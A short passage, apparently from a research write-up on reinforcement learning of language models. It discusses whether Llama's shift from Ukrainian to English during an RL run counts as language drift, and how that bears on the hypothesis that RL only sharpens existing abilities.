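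Whether a change of language counts as drift also affects the hypothesis about new abilities. Llama almost completely stopped using Ukrainian while learning very little that was new, because it could already solve most of the problems in English. If that change counts as drift, this run is a clear counterexample to the idea that sharpening leaves language alone. Otherwise, the run doesn't contradict the hypothesis, but the hypothesis no longer applies to the cases in which reinforcement learning has changed a model's language the most.
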